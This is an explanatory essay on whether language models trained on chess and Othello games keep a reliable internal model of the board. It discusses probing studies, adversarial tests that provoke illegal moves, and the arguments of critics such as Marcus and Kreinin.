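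Chess-GPT's results make it plausible that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct also tracks the board, but they don't prove it. If 50 million parameters and 16 million games are enough, a much larger model that had seen a similar number of games could have learned to do it too. But we don't know how many games gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct saw, and it also had to learn from a vast range of other text, whereas Chess-GPT could devote all of its capacity to chess. Similar moves also don't imply similar internal workings, since Othello-GPT apparently finds legal moves in more than one way within a single game. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct may have represented the board better than Chess-GPT, or it may have relied more on shortcuts that usually work, and we can't tell which from its higher rating.

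## The case that these models lack a reliable model of the board

Chess-GPT's internal board is approximate, and critics of language models think that is not good enough. Marcus made the best-known version of this argument in June 2025. He defines a world model as persistent, stable and updatable. Such models are common in ordinary software and even in simple animals. Alan Turing's 1949 chess program had one, and an ant keeps a running estimate of its position as it wanders so it can walk straight home.

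When Marcus asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, it correctly answered no and explained the rule in detail. In a separate conversation, a game sent in by a reader, ChatGPT tried to make that move. One illegal move alone would prove little, since everybody makes mistakes, but a person who could explain the rule that well would hardly ever break it. Newer models have also had trouble with the rules. Acher had forced illegal moves from o3 within four to six moves, and Marcus added in *GPT-5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* that Acher had seen GPT-5 struggle too.

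The programmer Yossi Kreinin, who blogs as yosefk (2025), described a way to provoke such errors in *LLMs aren't world models*. A friend who played better than Kreinin had found a new model at least as strong as himself, but Kreinin beat it by making weak moves that would have been rare in its training data. Around move 10 it tried to move a knight that wasn't there. When Kreinin tried again a year or two later, the model lost track of the board by move 9. Kreinin thinks that training rewards a model for predicting moves and commentary, and that knowing where the pieces are would help with this "very marginally, if at all".

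Chess-GPT is a counterexample to that explanation, since it came to represent the board just by learning to predict games. Illegal moves by chatbots also can't refute a finding about a different kind of model. Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had derived a world model from a network in games more complicated than Othello. Karvonen had published the chess result 15 months earlier, but neither the essay nor its footnotes mention it. One footnote does discuss work by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, who argued that language models can encode simple facts faithfully and still fail to use them faithfully in their answers, which is a milder criticism than saying they have no model at all.

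A chatbot's illegal move also doesn't show what went wrong. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) printed the board in the prompt and asked questions such as whether a piece was defended. GPT-5.5 got 47% of these wrong when it answered without first reasoning in text, and it can't have lost track of the position, because the board was in the prompt. On questions that required following a long series of moves without a board, it was wrong 85% of the time. With reasoning switched on, it made no errors on either kind of question. This shows that a language model can follow a game, but not that its activations contain a board, because a reasoning model can write out the position as it goes.

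### Why legal moves are a weak test

A more serious objection is that even a model that almost never breaks the rules, such as Chess-GPT, may not track the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, until every column is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column, so a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would make legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

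Guessing is much less likely to produce a legal move in chess. A typical position allows a few dozen moves out of about 4,000 possible pairs of starting and destination squares, so nobody could reach 99.8% by guessing. But two chess positions can have the same legal moves now and different ones later. For example, a king that has moved and returned to its original square cannot castle for the rest of the game. While a bishop stands between the king and rook, castling is impossible anyway, so a model that has failed to track the king's earlier moves makes no visible mistake until the bishop leaves.

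Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer continuations. Their compression test takes two histories that lead to the same position and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two histories that lead to different positions and checks whether the model allows the continuations that are legal in one but not the other.

They first applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi directions in Manhattan. The one trained on shortest routes chose a legal turn almost every time, and a probe could read the current intersection from its activations in 91% of cases. Its compression score was 0.10 out of 1. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random detour, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The training routes averaged about 40 steps, so roughly a third of routes would include a detour at that rate, and the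 model must have failed on nearly all of them.

Vafa's team also tested Othello models from Li's team. The model trained on random games did well on both tests, but the one trained on tournament games did badly and failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves on it. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa suggested that this was because random play includes the bad moves that champions avoid. Karvonen's explanation, that there were too few human games, would also fit.

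Vafa's team did not test a chess model, and their compression test would penalize Chess-GPT even if its internal board were perfect. Chess-GPT estimates the players' strength from their earlier moves, so it should predict different moves when strong and weak players reach the same position. The test also treats any move with a probability below 1% as ruled out, but a good predictor of human play gives legal but terrible moves very low probabilities.

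### A board made of many partial rules

Work on Othello-GPT suggests one way a model can be nearly always right and still have gaps. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, which Karvonen co-wrote, describes a rule that the model seems to apply in its first two layers. If someone plays on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts its estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards "the opponent's". This is a mistake if B4 or C4 belongs to the player. Later layers usually correct it, but the model takes longer to settle on the right answer.

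Othello has 1,036 local patterns of discs that can make a move legal. The researchers found single neurons that recognised about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to how far the game had gone, which helps predict legal moves because corners are rarely playable early on. The researchers couldn't rule out that the model had also learned one compact procedure, but their best guess was that it had learned only a large collection of such rules.

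A commenter replied that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If a transformer did all of them at once, they could look like a mass of unrelated rules. So whether the model has a proper board depends on whether the rules together give the right answer in every position, not on how many rules there are.

### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Soundness is the formal version of that requirement. Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal moves after a sequence of moves $s$, and let $m(s)$ be the move that the model chooses. The model is sound if

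$$m(s) \in W(s)$$

for every legal sequence $s$ after which the game can continue. It may ignore bad moves, and it may take the players' strength into account, as long as its own choice is always legal. One counterexample is enough to disprove soundness.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity looked for counterexamples in 24 transformers of 86 million parameters each. They used six sets of games: three of random games, one of 500,000 high-quality games, one of 8 million games played by Stockfish, and Karvonen's 16 million Lichess games. They trained four models on each set. One learned to predict the next move, and another learned to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves. For the other two, they used these same methods and trained a board probe at the same time. Models trained on the largest sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98%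 of the time in new games.

Each model then played Black against a program that always chose the legal move after which the model would give the highest probability to any single illegal reply. Balogh and Jelasity ran 1,000 trials per model, starting from ten-move openings taken from the training games. Most models failed in nearly every trial against at least one opponent.

The model trained to predict moves in Karvonen's Lichess games was among the hardest to break. These are its failure rates against different opponents:

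| How White chose moves | Familiar opening | After 20 random moves | After 40 | After 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To provoke an illegal reply | about 39% | 67% | 79% | 86% |
| At random | 11% | 24% | 36% | 50% |
| The model's own favourite legal move | 29% | 20% | 24% | 35% |
| To mislead the board probe | about 6% | 8% | 15% | 25% |

An opponent that played random moves from a familiar opening drew illegal moves in 4.9% of trials. This is close to the 4% or so expected from the model's ordinary error rate of 0.15% per move, since it made about 25 moves in such a game. The program that looked for errors found far more, so the model's mistakes are concentrated in positions that an opponent can steer towards. A refined version of the program made the model fail in 48% of trials from familiar openings. A newer transformer design, based on Meta's LLaMA, failed in 66% of trials under the original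 attack.

The figures for random openings support Kreinin's observation, though not the explanation for it. After 60 random moves, the model failed half the time even against random play. Chess-GPT tends to imitate weak players after strange moves, which may explain why it plays badly but not why it makes illegal moves, because even the weak players' games in the training data are legal. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did much better in Acher's games with random openings, nearly all of which it finished legally. But those openings were shorter, and Stockfish soon returned the games to more sensible play.

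### Illegal moves and false endings

Balogh and Jelasity counted false endings, where the model predicted that the game had ended when it hadn't, as failures along with illegal moves. When White played the model's own top-ranked moves, 21.2% of trials with the Lichess model failed through false endings and only 3.0% through illegal moves. The total failure rate was 28.7%, which leaves 4.5 percentage points unexplained. When the model chose the moves for both sides, 43% of games failed, probably in large part because of false endings.

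About 70% of the Lichess training games stop before checkmate or an automatic draw, usually because someone resigns after a blunder. A model that predicts an early end has learned a real pattern in those games, so the prediction is poor evidence that it has lost track of the board. The same applies to the "1-0" that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct wrote in lost positions. False endings also occur in models trained on games that people never cut short, so resignations don't fully explain them. The strongest attack on the model trained on 10 million random games succeeded in 97% of trials, but illegal moves accounted for only 44.5 percentage points of that, and false endings for 50.2.

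The strongest attack on the Lichess model probably produced mostly illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity say nearly all their attacks did, and this one is not among the notable exceptions they name.

Across the 24 models, two of the most common kinds of illegal move were moving a piece that was blocked or couldn't answer a check, and breaking more complicated rules, such as those for castling. A model could make these errors because it has the wrong board, or because it has the right board but a poor grasp of the rules. Moving a piece that isn't there shows that a model has the wrong board, but the models seldom did this.

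Many of the models became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves (counting each side's moves separately), the length of the longest game in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity took this as a sign that the models have no abstract board that would work at any length. But a GPT-2 transformer learns a separate code for each place in its input, and training never adjusts the codes for places beyond its longest training game. The model could therefore fail there even if it had represented the board well until then.

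### Does the model use the board that a probe finds?

Balogh and Jelasity also questioned whether a model's moves depend much on the board that a probe can read from it. They fitted a linear probe to the last layer of each model, and the probe for the Lichess model identified 97% of squares correctly. One opponent in their tests then chose the moves that made this probe most wrong. If the model used that board to choose its moves, errors in the board should have led to illegal moves, but this opponent caused fewer failures than random play did.

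Only 19% of the illegal moves that the model made against this opponent would have been legal on the board that the probe read. In the other 81% of cases, the probe's board was accurate enough to rule the move out. This resembles the failure in Marcus's footnote, where a model contains a fact but doesn't use it. Training the probe together with the model made the probe almost perfect, but the strongest attack still succeeded in about 35% of trials, down from 39%.

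The researchers also compared two gradients, one for the accuracy of the board and one for the accuracy of the next move. Each gives the direction in which a small change to the activations would most affect that accuracy. For the Lichess model the gradients were about 88 degrees apart on average, so a small change in the direction that most improved the board would do almost nothing for the move. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the activations are lists of 768 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large are nearly always close to a right angle. Predicting a human move is also mostly a matter of choosing among legal moves, and correcting a nearly correct board does little to help with that.

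These results seem to contradict Karvonen's finding that edits changed the model's moves, but the two papers seem to have tested different claims. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where Karvonen's edits to the smaller model had almost no effect. Edits to a middle layer worked, and the larger model's probe was most accurate at layer 12 of 16. The last layer may therefore hold only a leftover copy of the board, in which case misleading a probe that reads it would be weak evidence of how the model chose its move.

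This inference is based on the two papers but appears in neither. A direct test would repeat the attack with a probe on a middle layer. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and Karvonen does not appear to have replied. The outcome wouldn't affect the main result about reliability, because the attack that caused the most illegal moves didn't use a probe.

### How good does the board have to be?

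None of the 24 models is sound, but few people would require a world model to be sound. Even Marcus concedes that world models are not always fully accurate. The essay treats the Othello result as the only solid case for a world model in a generative system, though it also calls that model "alleged". Othello-GPT's top prediction is illegal about once in 10,000 moves. If Othello-GPT would still count as having a world model, then some errors are tolerable, and the argument about chess is over how many are acceptable and where they occur.

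Chess-GPT only partly meets Marcus's definition. Its internal board is updatable, because it changes with each new move. It isn't persistent in the way a chess program's board is, because a transformer works out the position again from the list of moves. The board is nearly always stable in ordinary human games, but Balogh and Jelasity's results suggest that a similar model's board becomes much less stable in strange positions.

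Researchers have no agreed test that could settle whether these models have a reliable model of the board. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), which reviews some of this work, notes that different tests can lead to different conclusions. For example, Vafa's team found that training on random games gave an Othello model a more coherent picture of the game, while Balogh and Jelasity found that chess models trained on random games were easier to break than those trained on Lichess games.

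Defenders of the models often reply that people make illegal moves too. Kreinin rejects this excuse because a person who gave the same wrong answer in a test would get no points for it, and a language model exists only to answer questions. That standard is fair for deciding whether to rely on a program, but it is less useful for deciding whether the program has a world model, since we don't conclude from a player's occasional illegal move that the player has no idea where the pieces are.

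The model has no view of the board, so it should be compared with a person playing blindfold. A competent player who can see the board doesn't start breaking the rules because the opponent plays oddly, but a blindfold player might well lose track after 60 random moves. Nobody could run the strongest attack on a blindfold player, because it requires the exact probability of every reply. The games against random moves would be easy to repeat with blindfold players, and without such a test we don't know how far the model's 50% failure rate is from a human one.
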